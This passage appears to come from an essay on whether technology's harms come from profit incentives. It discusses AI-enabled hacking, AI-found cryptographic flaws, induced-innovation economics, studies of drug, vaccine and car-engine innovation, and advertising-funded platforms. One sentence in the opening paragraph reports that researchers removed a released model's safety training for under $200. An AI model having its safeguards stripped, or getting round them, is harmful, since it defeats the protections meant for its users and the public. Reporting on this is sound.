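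AI models that anyone can download raise a mild version of the same problem. A developer that publishes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can no longer watch how people use the model or withdraw it. Users can also remove its safeguards. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues showed that they could undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a model Meta had released, for less than $200. A reader who commented on Schneier and Sanders's essay objected that cheap hacking, and perhaps soon biological weapons, are capabilities we don't want anybody to have, so the problem is the technology, not who profits from it.

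Another reader quoted a report in *The Register* about a July 2026 attack on Taiwanese government systems and the island's nuclear safety agency. According to analysis by Dream, an Israeli security company, suspected Chinese operatives used publicly available AI tools to break into 85 government accounts and extract more than 2,500 personnel records in four days. The tools reportedly looked for familiar weaknesses such as guessable passwords, so AI made the attack faster and cheaper more than it supplied new methods. Even so, faster and cheaper attacks change who can carry them out. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, because AI was making sophisticated attacks cheaper (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)).

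Cryptography is a purer example. The encryption that protects web traffic relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, impractical to solve without a secret key. If somebody finds a shortcut, the protection fails for everyone who uses that method. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption methods on which internet security depends. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies told the US government, are withholding their methods, and see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

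The companies did not name the affected algorithms. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company briefed on the findings, advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). These two methods secure most online banking.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described how researchers used an AI model to find better attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. In all these cases the danger doesn't depend on the discoverer's motive. A spy agency, a criminal gang or a university could use the same shortcut. The work is also useful whoever does it, because cryptographers trust a method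 only after many people have tried to break it.

### Is AI inherently political?

In *Extinction-level capitalism* (2026), the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick applies Winner's second claim to AI, arguing that it threatens democracy even if it works as intended. Companies buy it mainly to replace workers. People who lose their earnings come to depend on AI companies for cheap or free goods and services, and perhaps for basic needs. They lose the leverage they had over industry as workers and become reluctant to use the leverage they have over government as voters. Butterick compares this with oil states, where governments live on oil revenue and so depend less on taxpayers and their consent.

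Butterick acknowledges that he is making two different arguments. He treats AI's usefulness to hackers as a risk of the technology itself. For its effects on jobs and wealth, he thinks we should see AI as a "capitalist instrument" that speeds up existing trends. Yet he calls the effects on jobs and wealth inherently political. By Winner's standard, a technology is inherently political only if it brings the same arrangement of power under other owners too. Butterick's argument doesn't show this, because it starts from companies' wish to cut their wage bills.

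Butterick's treatment of Winner's tomato harvester has the same problem. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, developed the machine, which was too expensive for small growers. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Butterick offers the harvester as an example of inherently political technology, but Winner used it to illustrate his first claim, about design. The difference matters because a smaller, cheaper harvester might have kept more growers in business.

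Butterick could make more use of the comparison with oil, which supports his argument. Venezuela's oil company belonged to the state, and monarchies control the Gulf's oil, so a concentrated source of wealth can weaken democracy without private profit. Norway, however, put its oil money into a public fund and remains a robust democracy. Butterick answers that this took decades of careful preparation and still caused social harm. That makes Norway hard to copy, but it also means that oil can lead to more than one political outcome.

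### What profit still controls

Someone who blames incentives can accept that some capabilities are dangerous no matter who has them, and still argue that profit governs how fast they arrive and how widely they spread.

The reply is convincing about speed. Butterick cites an estimate of $700 billion for capital spending on AI in 2026, and investors provide such sums because they expect a return. Speed matters because defenders need time. Replacements for the vulnerable cryptography already exist, so the harm will depend largely on how many organisations have switched before an attacker finds the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now, but have moved the date to the first half of 2027. Incentives also help to explain delays in switching, because a company that postpones an upgrade saves money while its customers bear much of the risk.

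Things other than profit also speed up development. States have built weapons at great speed without any market, and the joint statement points out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. The companies also use this point to argue against slowing down, which suits their business, but it may still be true.

The reply is weaker on the spread of capabilities, because the profit motive both encourages and limits it. A company that sells access to a model wants more customers, but it also has a reason to keep the parameters secret, and it can monitor its customers and cut them off. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to impress investors before going public, while reassuring governments about risk. OpenAI said it would initially limit the strongest hacking capabilities of its Astra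 model to trusted testers. Developers who give models away, with the Chinese government's encouragement, cannot restrict access in this way.

Schneier and Sanders cite China's success with such models as evidence that any pledge to scale back deployment would be futile. If they are right, the new taxes and corporate duties they propose for the United States would not contain the dangerous capabilities either, but could still change who bears the energy costs and who gets the profits.

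Incentives have the least effect on whether the danger exists. Two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses separately, which fits Heilbroner's point about simultaneous discovery. But they were running similar tests for similar reasons, so this is weaker evidence than a match between two different economies would be. A public laboratory with an equally capable model could have found the same weaknesses and put the same systems at risk, though it might not have had the money to build such a model by 2026.

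## How do expected profits decide what gets invented?

Companies pay for research when they expect a return on it, so profit influences which technologies exist as well as how people use them. Economists use the term "direction of innovation" for the kinds of technology people develop, as distinct from how fast technology advances overall. Noble attributed the choice between two kinds of machine tool largely to managers' wish for control, but economists have mostly explained such choices by prices.

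### Expensive labour

In "Distribution and Economic Progress", a chapter of *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks asked why so many important inventions saved labour and so few saved capital. Wireless was the standard example of a capital-saving invention, and he found others hard to identify. He thought people might notice labour-saving machines more because they caused more conflict, but that this explained only part of the difference. He also doubted that the science of the previous two centuries had happened to favour machinery, since wireless also came out of physics.

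His own explanation, now called induced innovation, was that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "a spur to invention". When one input becomes expensive, people look for methods that use less of it. Capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, so labour had become relatively expensive and inventors had reason to look for ways to use less of it.

Hicks called an invention labour-saving if it raises the output from an extra unit of capital by a larger proportion than the output from an extra worker. Such an invention may still raise wages, but it always reduces labour's share of national income. He also argued that, under competition, firms can profitably adopt an invention only if it eventually increases total output. So a machine can make a country richer while reducing workers' share of national income, even if nobody intended to reduce it.

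In the 1960s, economists turned this idea into mathematics, as Acemoglu (2001) recounts in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*. In their models, firms choose whichever improvements cut costs fastest. If a firm spends 60 on wages and 40 on machinery, making its workers 10 per cent more productive saves about 6, and doing the same for its machinery saves about 4. The firm therefore tends to choose improvements that make workers more productive. But the economists only assumed that firms behave this way, and they had no good account of who does the inventing or how that person makes money from it.

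### What an inventor can collect

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) treats an invention as information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge its value until they know it, and once they know it they no longer need to pay. Anyone who buys it can reproduce it cheaply. Research is also risky, and inventors cannot fully insure against failure, because full insurance would leave them little reason to succeed.

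Patents only partly help inventors profit from their discoveries. In Arrow's example, someone discovers after long tests that a certain metal resists heat. A patent might make manufacturers pay to use the discovery, but it would be much harder to charge a second inventor who hears of the result and tests chemically similar metals. The problem is worst for basic research, because its only use is to help other researchers.

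Once an invention exists, letting one more person use it costs almost nothing, so the ideal price is close to zero. A patent that works well lets its owner charge more, which keeps some people from using the invention. Arrow remarked that an ideal socialist economy would separate the inventor's reward from any charge to users. According to two of his colleagues, the Soviet Union did this.

Arrow also showed that inventors tend to collect a smaller share of a large improvement than of a small one. Suppose competing firms make a product for 10 a unit and sell it for 10, and an outsider finds a way to make it for 8. The outsider can charge a royalty of 2 a unit and collect the whole saving. Suppose instead that the new method cuts the cost to 2, and customers will buy 6 units at a price of 10 or 7 units at a price of 9. A royalty of 8 brings in 48, and a royalty of 7 brings in 49. The outsider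 chooses 7, the price drops to 9, and customers keep part of the benefit. Arrow tentatively inferred from cases like this that markets are biased against major inventions. A monopolist has less reason to invent than the outsider because it already profits from the old method. If that profit was 9, switching to the new method adds only 40.

Economists use the word appropriability for the share of an invention's value that its developer can collect as revenue. According to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming kept about 2.2 per cent of the total gain from their innovations after the Second World War. They captured about 7 per cent at first, but their share shrank over time. Defenders of capitalism can fairly point out that nearly all the gain went to other people.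 However, the estimate relies on ordinary economic statistics, which leave out most externalities.

Investors sometimes expect much more. The market value of "new economy" companies, such as computer and internet firms, rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. Nordhaus calculated that such a rise would be justified if innovators could keep 90 per cent of the gains. Investors put money where they expect profit, and in those years they apparently expected far too much.

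### Two projects

Research goes in the wrong direction when developers can collect more of the value of some projects than of others, or when some projects harm people who have no say in them. A low share alone does not have this effect. If every inventor kept the same 2.2 per cent of the value of their invention, there would be too little research, but the projects with the largest benefits for their cost would still be the most profitable.

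Suppose a company can invest in either of two projects, each costing 5.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of development** | 5 | 5 |
| **Revenue to the developer** | 10 | 3 |
| **Effect on everyone else** | −8 | +12 |
| **Developer's profit** | 5 | −2 |
| **Net gain to society** | −3 | 10 |

The company builds A, which earns it 5 and leaves society 3 worse off. It skips B, which would have left society 10 better off, because building B would lose the company 2. Nobody in the company needs to be malicious or even aware of the harm. A charge of more than 5 would stop A, and a subsidy of more than 2 would make B worth building, if somebody could measure the effects on everyone else.

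General Motors' preference for lead over alcohol, whose use in fuel it could not patent, was partly a choice of this kind.

### Scarce workers or many customers

Hicks's argument implies that inventors concentrate on whichever input is scarce and expensive. But an inventor also wants customers, and an abundant input gives a new machine more users. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, combines the two forces in one model. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, starts with two groups of workers. Let Z be the number of graduates and L the number of other workers. (In other applications Z can be capital.) Each group makes its own good with its own kind of machine. Inventors design the machines and have a monopoly on selling them. The reward for inventing a machine for graduates, relative to the reward for inventing one for other workers, is

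(pZ/pL)^(1/β) × (Z/L)

Here pZ is the price of the good that graduates make, and pL is the price of the good that other workers make. The share of each good's revenue that goes to its workers is β, and the rest pays for machines. Since β is less than 1, the power 1/β is greater than 1, so a 1 per cent rise in a good's price raises spending on its machines by more than 1 per cent.

The part with prices is the price effect, which makes inventions for the scarcer group more profitable because the good that group makes is expensive, much as Hicks supposed. The part with Z/L is the market-size effect, which makes inventions for the larger group more profitable. If the number of graduates doubles, inventors have twice as many potential users, but the good graduates make becomes cheaper, so the two effects pull in opposite directions.

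The elasticity of substitution, written σ, determines which effect is stronger. Hicks introduced it in the same chapter to measure how easily employers can replace one group with the other. If graduates' relative wage falls by 1 per cent, employers raise the ratio of graduates to other workers by 2 per cent when σ is 2, but by only half a per cent when σ is 0.5.

NZ is the number of types of machine for graduates, and NL is the number for other workers. In the model, the price effect is proportional to (NZ × Z)/(NL × L) raised to the power −1/σ, because the good that graduates make gets cheaper as they become more numerous and productive. Inventors move to whichever field pays better, and their new machines lower the price of the good made there, until both fields pay equally well. At that point, NZ/NL is proportional to (Z/L)^(σ−1). The table shows what happens when Z/L doubles.

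| | σ = 2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Market-size effect** | × 2 | × 2 |
| **Price effect** | × 0.71 | × 0.25 |
| **Relative reward for graduates' machines, at first** | × 1.41 | × 0.5 |
| **Relative technology (NZ/NL), in the end** | × 2 | × 0.71 |

When employers can easily substitute graduates for other workers, an increase in graduates leads inventors to develop more technology for them, and that technology doubles relative to technology for other workers. When substitution is hard, the price of what graduates produce falls sharply, and inventors turn to machines for the other workers. When the elasticity of substitution between the two groups (σ) is 1, the effects of having more graduates and a lower price for their output offset each other, so the direction of invention does not change.

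The new technology raises employers' relative demand for graduates in both of the table's cases. At σ = 0.5, employers need the two groups to work together, so better machines for non-graduates make graduates more valuable. If σ is above 2, technology responds so strongly that an increase in the number of graduates eventually raises their relative wage. Acemoglu offers this as an explanation for why the pay advantage of American graduates first fell and then rose sharply from the 1980s, even though there were many more of them. He also suggests that early nineteenth-century inventors made so many machines that replaced skilled craftsmen because the number of unskilled workers in British cities had grown so much. If he is right, a market-size effect caused part of the Luddites' losses.

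### Why a bias can persist

In this version of the model, past inventions do not make further research in one field easier than in the other. In practice, researchers build on earlier work, much of it in their own field. Past investment in a technology therefore makes further investment in it more attractive, an effect economists call path dependence.

Acemoglu uses a number between 0 and 1, δ, to represent how much inventions build on earlier ones in their own field. When δ is 0, earlier inventions in either field help both equally, and when δ is 1, they help only their own. A scientist in the more advanced field, Z, is more productive than one in field L by a factor of NZ/NL, the ratio of the two fields' technology levels, raised to the power δ. That ratio then moves with Z/L, the relative supply of the two factors of production, raised to the power (σ−1)/(1−δσ), where σ is the elasticity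 of substitution between the factors. With σ at 2 and δ at 0.25, doubling Z/L quadruples the relative technology, whereas with δ at 0 it would only double it.

When one technology is ahead of another, research on it is more productive, but the good it produces is cheaper, so each invention earns less. Suppose that σ is 2 and that engines burning fossil fuel are twice as advanced as clean ones. If δ is 0.25, research on fossil-fuel engines is 1.19 times as productive as research on clean ones, but each invention earns 0.71 times as much. The product is 0.84, so research on fossil-fuel engines pays 16 per cent less, and clean technology catches up. If δ is 0.75, research on fossil-fuel engines is 1.68 times as productive. The product is then 1.19, so that research pays 19 per cent more, and the gap widens.

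*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) shows that the outcome depends on whether δ is below or above 1/σ. When δ is below 1/σ, the economy settles at the same balance wherever it started, so a temporary advantage eventually disappears. A permanent incentive to develop the wrong technology still has a permanent effect. When δ is above 1/σ, almost any starting point ends with only one technology advancing. Which one advances depends partly on which was ahead at the start, and it may not be the better one.

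This is why correcting an incentive may not change which technology gets developed. With σ at 2 and δ at 0.75, suppose new rules halved the relative reward for research on fossil-fuel engines. If those engines had more than a 16-fold lead, research on them would still be more profitable than research on the alternative. The same reasoning could apply to numerical control, since the US Air Force gave it a large head start over record-playback, but nobody has measured δ for machine tools.

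The values of σ and δ are hard to know in general. In 2001 Acemoglu thought the available data could not settle how strong path dependence was, but he later estimated it for particular industries. *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation* (Donald, 2023) replaces the single number for path dependence with a network of links between technologies. Donald finds that the size and speed of a change in direction depend on that network and on how easily producers can substitute one technology for another. If designers of electric cars can learn much from work on petrol cars, petrol's lead is less of an obstacle.

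### What the market overproduces

Acemoglu's 2023 model also covers harm to other people, as in project A. Suppose σ is 2, there is no path dependence, and companies make the same markup (the margin of price over cost) on two technologies. One is harmless, and the other causes harm equal to a fifth of what it adds to output. The market then develops the harmful technology, relative to the harmless one, about 1.6 times as far as would be best for society. If δ is 0.25, the figure rises to about 2.4, because path dependence magnifies the effect of leaving the harm unpriced.

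Differences in markup cause a similar bias. An inventor earns more from a product that sells for far more than it costs to make, even if the high price means fewer people use it. Acemoglu mentions Yervoy, a melanoma drug that went on sale in 2011 at $120,000 for four doses and extends life by about four months. Treatments like this appear to have higher markups than prevention, which would draw research away from prevention even if prevention did more good.

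Profit can mislead inventors, but so can fads and researchers' ideals. Acemoglu suggests that many AI researchers admire systems that match human performance, and so work on automation instead of tools that make people more productive. He leaves fads and ideals out of his calculations because they are hard to measure.

### What the theory assumes

The model depends on the assumptions that inventors have a good idea of what each field will pay and can move freely between fields. It also assumes a fixed number of scientists, so more research on one technology always means less on the other. In the model, all income goes to a single representative household, so a dismissed worker's loss and a shareholder's equal gain cancel out. This leaves out Marx and Hinton's complaint about who gains and who loses, unless someone adds it back as a separate social cost, which Acemoglu says is possible.

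The theory applies to anyone who chooses projects by the revenue they expect, so it isn't by itself an argument against capitalism either. A state-owned company with a revenue target would pick project A for the same reason a private company does, and a private company that had to pay for the harm would not pick it.

Arrow and Acemoglu also compare the market with an ideal in which somebody knows the value of every project and assigns scientists accordingly, but no actual government has that knowledge. Acemoglu thinks competing companies and scientists are best placed to experiment with new methods, and he wants governments to correct distortions they can measure without trying to pick winners. Arrow went further and concluded that society would get the right amount of research only if funders "not governed by profit-and-loss criteria" paid for it. But he also cited his colleague Charles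 Hitch, who had argued that government funders avoid risky projects and centralise too much.

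## What evidence is there that changing incentives changes inventions?

If Hicks and Acemoglu are right, inventors should change what they work on when the expected reward changes. This is hard to check because a large market may be the result of past inventions, such as good drugs that sell well, instead of the cause of new ones. Economists therefore look for rewards that changed for some outside reason, such as an ageing population or a new tax, and compare the products that the change affected with those it didn't. Much of this research is on medicines and energy, where regulators and patent offices record new products by type.

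### Ageing Americans and new drugs

*Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) uses the ageing of the American baby boomers to study how market size affects drug development. People take different drugs at different ages. Those under 30 use the most antibiotics, for example, and those between 30 and 60 use the most antivirals. As the boomers reached middle age, the market for young people's drugs shrank and the market for middle-aged people's drugs grew, regardless of what chemists were discovering.

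Acemoglu and Linn divided drugs into 33 types and estimated the potential market for each from the number and income of people in each age group. They held each group's spending habits fixed, so that a successful new drug could not inflate the measure. They counted the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1970 and 2000. When the potential market for a type of drug grew by 1 per cent, the number of new non-generic drugs of that type rose by about 4 per cent, and the number with an active ingredient new to the American market rose by about as much.

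The fourfold response is more plausible because the actual use of drugs also grew by about 4 per cent for every 1 per cent of growth in the potential market. The number of new drugs therefore rose roughly in proportion to use. Drugs with new ingredients seemed to respond most to the size of the market five years ahead, which suggests that companies planned for the predictable ageing of the population. The estimates barely changed when Acemoglu and Linn allowed for public research grants.

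The chief weakness is that the result depends heavily on antibiotics. Without them, the estimate for non-generic drugs falls from 3.8 to 1.7 per cent and is no longer statistically significant. The estimate for drugs with new ingredients stays above 4 per cent but is also no longer significant.

*Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2014) found a much weaker response. The study used worldwide sales data for about a decade and predicted the size of each market from national income and deaths from the relevant diseases. A market that was 10 per cent larger attracted only about 2.3 per cent more new drugs, and it took about $2.5 billion in extra revenue to bring out one more. Dubois and colleagues suggest that competition cuts profits as a market fills up, or that companies run out of easy discoveries. They describe Acemoglu and Linn's estimate as markedly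 higher than the others in the literature, many of which are about 5 per cent for a market 10 per cent larger. The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks, because Acemoglu and Linn measured potential markets and Dubois and colleagues measured actual sales. Even so, a market 10 per cent larger may bring anywhere from about 2.5 to 10 per cent more new drugs.

### Vaccine policy

Between 1986 and 1993 the US government made three changes meant to get more people vaccinated, which also made some vaccines more profitable. In 1986 it set up a compensation fund that shielded manufacturers from lawsuits over several childhood vaccines, including those for polio and whooping cough. In 1991 it recommended that all infants get the hepatitis B vaccine. In 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to cover flu vaccination.

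Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) compared vaccines for the six affected diseases or groups of diseases with vaccines for diseases the policies did not affect. The policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in new clinical trials, with the increase beginning about a year after each change. An extra dollar of expected annual revenue led to about 6 cents of extra annual investment. Finkelstein found no rise in trials before the policies took effect, so the government was probably not responding to a scientific breakthrough.

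The study covers only six cases, and the increase is obvious in the raw numbers for four of them. Finkelstein also found no effect on tests in animals or on patents, which come earlier in vaccine development. The data on animal tests are patchy and researchers patent relatively little vaccine research, so she may have missed a small effect. But the result suggests that companies mostly responded by testing ideas they already had.

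Extra trials did not always benefit the public. Finkelstein calculated that for most of the diseases, companies were only competing for each other's sales with vaccines that improved little on the old ones. But for one disease, the gain from better vaccines was larger than the gain from giving more people the existing vaccine.

A later reform gave a similar result. In 2006 Medicare began to subsidise prescription drugs through a scheme called Part D. Dubois and colleagues cite a study by Blume-Kohout and Sood, who found that early-stage clinical trials rose by 2.8 per cent for every 1 per cent that the scheme added to a market. In *Market Size and Research*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021) looked for an effect on the scientific research that comes before drug development. They found no causal relationship between market size and this research in the decade after the reform, so scientists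 apparently did not change what they studied.

### The patent clock and cancer

In the five years or so before 2015, the FDA approved eight new drugs for lung cancer, all for patients with the most advanced form. One of them, Avastin, extended patients' lives from 10.3 months to 12.3. The FDA had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, argue that the patent system is part of the reason, because it favours drugs that companies can test quickly:

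1. A company normally applies for a patent when it discovers a drug, because a rival might apply first or news of the drug might leak out. The patent lasts 20 years from that application.
2. The company cannot sell the drug until clinical trials show that it works. For cancer, this usually means showing that patients live longer.
3. People with early cancer often live for many years anyway, so a trial has to follow them for much longer before any difference appears.
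4. Every extra year of trials removes a year of sales under patent. When the patent expires, competitors sell cheap copies.
5. So a company can prefer a drug that adds two months at the end of life to one that would prevent the disease, even if the second would do far more good.

Two prostate cancer trials that reported results in 2011 show the difference. A private company paid for the 3-year trial for men whose cancer had spread, while the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the 18-year trial for men with early cancer.

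The same two durations can be put into Budish and colleagues' model. Suppose a company patents two equally useful drugs before their trials begin, and a year of use is worth 5 per cent less for each year people have to wait for it, because they prefer benefits sooner and a better drug may come along. The table converts each drug's future use into the equivalent number of years of use today.

| | Trials take 3 years | Trials take 18 years |
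|---|---|---|
| **Years of patent left at launch** | 17 | 2 |
| **Value to society, in equivalent years of use** | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| **Value to the company, in equivalent years of patented sales** | 10.0 | 0.8 |

The longer trial cuts the drug's value to society by a little over half, and its value to the company by more than 90 per cent. Society also has reason to prefer quick projects, but much less than the company does. The company's bias towards quick projects gets worse if its managers are more impatient than society. If they discount each year by a further 5 per cent, the drug's value to the company falls to 6.2 with the shorter trial and 0.3 with the longer one. American law extends some drug patents, which reduces the effect.

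To test whether companies behave this way, Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival data for 201 groups of patients, sorted by type and stage of cancer. Where the five-year survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9 per cent fewer trials. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread, and just over 6,000 to those with early, localised cancer. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

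Early cancers might have fewer trials because they are harder to study or because patients want the drugs less, rather than because the trials take longer. Budish and colleagues tested this with leukaemias and other blood cancers, for which the FDA accepts changes in blood cells as evidence that a drug works. Companies can therefore finish a trial quickly even if patients live for a long time. Among blood cancers, longer survival did not mean fewer trials. Blood cancers with short survival had about as many trials as other cancers with short survival, so blood cancers were not easier to study in general.

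This test shows that shorter trials attract more research, but a government that cared only about health would respond to shorter trials too. So Budish and colleagues also compared private with public funding. Both declined as survival rose, but private funding declined more. Essentially all the trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor received public money. The FDA had approved six drugs for preventing cancer of any kind, and each relied on publicly funded trials or on a quicker measure than survival. Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long trials.

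The study's main weakness is that it can't separate the effect of the patent clock from that of managers' impatience. The difference matters for the argument about capitalism because the patent clock is a rule that legislators wrote and could change, for instance by starting the 20 years when the drug goes on sale, while impatience comes from how investors and managers behave. The registry also lists no sponsor for about half the trials, and other research has found little evidence that stronger patents lead to more research overall.

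### Diseases of people who cannot pay

For a drug company, market size is the number of patients multiplied by what they, their insurers or their governments will pay. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, a company does no research on a disease if expected sales are too low to cover the cost of capital. They cite the economist Michael Kremer's argument that there is too little research on malaria and similar diseases because the people who suffer from them cannot pay much. Their study cannot test this argument because it uses American patients and American drug approvals.

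Counts of new drugs are consistent with Kremer's argument. In a 2002 paper in *The Lancet*, Patrice Trouiller and colleagues found that only 16 of the 1,393 new drugs companies brought to market between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. The tropical diseases include sleeping sickness and Chagas disease, which the World Health Organization (WHO) calls neglected tropical diseases. But we can't tell from this count that poverty is the reason, because the parasites that cause many of these diseases are also hard to attack.

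The drug eflornithine is better evidence, because the science was already done. Researchers first studied it as a cancer treatment, then found that it cured a late and otherwise fatal stage of sleeping sickness in Africa. Its manufacturer stopped making it in the 1990s because it was unprofitable. In 2000 the FDA approved a cream with the same active ingredient to slow the growth of women's facial hair. The following year, after a campaign by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, the manufacturer agreed to donate the sleeping sickness drug through the WHO.

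The facial-hair cream and the sleeping sickness drug differed in who could pay for them, and no scientific obstacle explains why the sleeping sickness drug disappeared. But one case doesn't show how many other drugs are missing for the same reason.

Having patients who can't pay is a different problem from having few patients. Rare diseases in rich countries also have small markets, but the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave companies incentives to work on them. Acemoglu and Linn mention a study by Lichtenberg and Waldfogel, who found that death rates from rare diseases then fell relative to those from other diseases and credited the Act. A few insured patients can support a high price, but a much larger number of patients without money can't unless somebody else pays.

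### Fuel prices and car engines

Economists can also test the theory with energy prices, because a change in the price of oil or in fuel taxes alters the reward for saving energy. Acemoglu and Linn describe research by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins on air conditioners sold at the American retailer Sears. Between 1960 and 1980 the typical model became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. Between 1980 and 1990 its cost barely changed but it became much more efficient, which the researchers attributed to higher energy prices.

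Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied American patents from 1970 to 1994. He found that higher energy prices and better existing knowledge for inventors to build on both had strong positive effects on energy-saving inventions. He measured the quality of that knowledge using citations between patents. Leaving out this measure distorted the results, so a study of prices alone may be misleading.

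The weakness of Popp's study is that it used nationwide totals. Energy prices jumped in the 1970s along with inflation and recession, and any of these could have affected what companies invented.

*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) avoids much of this problem by comparing carmakers with one another. Fuel prices moved differently from country to country, largely because of taxes, so a company that sold mainly in the United States faced different price changes from one that sold mainly in Germany. The paper estimates each company's exposure to these changes from the countries where it patented between 1965 and 1985, assuming that companies patent where they expect to sell.

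The study covers 3,412 companies and individual inventors between 1986 and 2005, and counts only inventions valuable enough to patent in Europe, Japan and the United States. It classes patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as "clean" and those for internal combustion engines as "dirty". When a company faced 10 per cent higher fuel prices, it produced about 10 per cent more clean patents and about 6 per cent fewer dirty ones.

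The data also support the theory of path dependence. A company whose stock of past dirty patents was 10 per cent larger later produced 5.6 per cent more dirty patents but only 1.4 per cent more clean ones. A company also produced 2.7 per cent more clean patents where other companies' clean research in the same countries was 10 per cent larger. Because dirty technology had a long lead, Aghion and colleagues projected that at 2005 fuel prices the stock of clean knowledge would not catch up until well after 2030. For it to catch up by 2020, fuel prices would have had to rise by 40 per cent.

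These projections are rough, and they assume that companies would respond to a large, permanent price rise as they did to smaller changes. The study's main weakness is that it measures patents, so its results don't show how many of the clean inventions reached the road or how much pollution they prevented. Also, the patents labeled "dirty" include some for inventions that help by making combustion engines burn less fuel.

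### What else sets the direction

Scientists cannot change fields as freely as Acemoglu's model assumes. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, found that energy inventors are highly specialised and very few hold patents in both clean and dirty technologies. They still respond to prices. Dugoua and Gerarden estimate that clean patenting would rise by about a third in the medium run if the price of natural gas rose enough to reflect the damage its carbon emissions do. But somebody who has spent 20 years on gas turbines is unlikely to start designing solar cells because gas has become expensive, so a large change of direction has to wait partly for new people to enter the field.

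Scientists also choose problems that look solvable. Budish and colleagues recount that the pathologist Sidney Farber tested an early form of chemotherapy on leukaemia in the 1940s because doctors could count white blood cells, so he could see quickly whether a drug was working. Companies today favour blood cancers partly for a similar reason, so a pattern that looks like the effect of profit can also come from scientists' wish for a clear answer.

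Some opportunities also come from luck. According to a newspaper report that Dubois and colleagues quote, Ardea Biosciences discovered by accident that an AIDS drug it was developing might work against gout. The company then shifted its focus to gout because it hoped for $1 billion a year in sales.

Governments also influence what gets invented, because they pay for a great deal of research. In 2004 the US National Institutes of Health spent $28.5 billion on research, while members of the main American drug industry association reported spending about $40 billion. About three-quarters of the cancer trials with a known sponsor in Budish and colleagues' data had public funding, although the registry may be more likely to record public sponsors than private ones.

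### How far the evidence goes

The studies are good evidence that a somewhat larger profit from one kind of product leads to somewhat more inventions of that kind. They find this across different industries, outside changes and measures of invention, but they disagree about how strong the effect is. If a market halved, a response like the one Dubois and colleagues found would reduce the number of new drugs by about 15 per cent, while a proportional response would reduce it by half. These figures extrapolate beyond the changes that the researchers observed.

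Evidence that inventions respond to a change in incentives does not show how much of the overall pattern of invention comes from profit. Acemoglu and Linn's method deliberately removes all lasting differences between types of drug, because some diseases are always harder to treat than others. It can help explain why antivirals became more common over time, but not why there were more heart drugs than malaria drugs to begin with. Their estimate would be the same whether profit accounted for most of that difference or very little of it.

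These studies give even less support to the claim that profit causes most of technology's harms. Most of them count drugs, trials or patents, not harm. Budish and colleagues do estimate a harm, but it comes from treatments that nobody developed, while critics of technology are usually concerned with products that exist. The incentives also changed within economies where private companies made the drugs and cars, so the studies can't show what a different system would have invented.

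The car study doesn't fully support either side of the argument. It supports critics who say that companies chose dirty engines partly because fuel was cheap and its price left out much of the cost of pollution. But the same companies, still seeking profit, moved towards cleaner engines when fuel became more expensive. This suggests that the price of fuel was more to blame than private ownership, at least for the part of the harm that changed with the price.

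## How does advertising revenue shape a platform's design?

Most social media companies give their service away and earn their money from advertisers. Carmakers, by contrast, earn theirs from drivers, so higher fuel prices gave them a reason to change their engines. Critics such as Zuboff trace many of social media's faults to its reliance on advertising.

### What an extra minute is worth

The revenue of an advertising-funded platform is

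users × hours per user × ads per hour × price per ad

Suppose 100 million people each use a service for half an hour a day and see 20 ads an hour, and advertisers pay half a cent per ad. The users see a billion ads a day, which bring in $5 million. If the designers can keep everyone there for six more minutes a day, the company earns another $1 million a day.

A service that charged the same people a flat $1.50 a month would also earn about $5 million a day, but the six extra minutes would increase its revenue only if they kept people from cancelling or attracted new subscribers. To earn an extra $1 million a day, it would need 20 million more subscribers.

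Raising the ad load, the amount of advertising per unit of time, from 20 ads an hour to 24 would also add $1 million a day if users still spent half an hour a day on the platform. But if they cut that to 25 minutes, they would see ten ads a day, as before, and the company would gain nothing. The price per ad depends partly on how well the company can identify people likely to respond, which gives it a reason to collect data about its users.

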